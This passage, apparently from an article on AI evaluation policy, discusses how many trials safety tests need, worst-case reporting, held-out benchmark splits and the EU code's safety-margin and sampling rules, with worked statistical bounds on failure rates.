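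The draft treats the number of trials per item as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement. They point out that a developer can fix an agent that always fails on the same tasks, but doesn't know what to fix when an equally accurate agent fails on different tasks each time. They also want evaluators to report the severity of failures and the worst outcomes, and to stop presenting single runs as proof of reliable capability. Their argument is convincing for safety claims, because one run cannot distinguish a question the model always answers harmlessly from one it answers harmlessly 98% of the time.

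In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, went further. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running several trials per item, reporting standard errors or intervals, and expecting some variation even at temperature zero. It suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. Evaluators who report worst-case statistics need to state the number of trials, because the worst result seen can only stay the same or get worse as trials are added.

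The network also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and reporting results only on the rest. This avoids tuning the test to the questions it is scored on, but leaves less data for the final result. The guide's rule of thumb is to reserve 20% to 30% of the items for the final result. Out of 300 safety prompts, 60 to 90 would remain, and zero failures would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 4.9% with 60 prompts or 3.3% with 90, instead of 0.99% with all 300.

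The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mainly covers tests of capability. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also does not cover how to interpret results. A developer whose model gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts will therefore find advice on running the test, but not on how to interpret that result.

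The EU code comes closest to a rule for decisions. The European Commission explains that it is voluntary but gives providers a way to demonstrate compliance with binding law. Providers that follow it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. Statistically, these provisions favour showing that the risk is below a limit over merely finding no significant danger. But the code has no formula for the margin, and it accepts estimates of risk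 in words as well as numbers.

It also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which it defines as giving consistent results under the same conditions. A greedy run on controlled hardware meets that definition even if one in 50 answers would be harmful under sampling. Two other provisions offer more protection. Evaluators must have enough computing power for reruns, and providers must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more on request. Five can show an official what the test looked like, but if 2% of the answers were harmful, a sample of five would have only about a 10% chance of including one.
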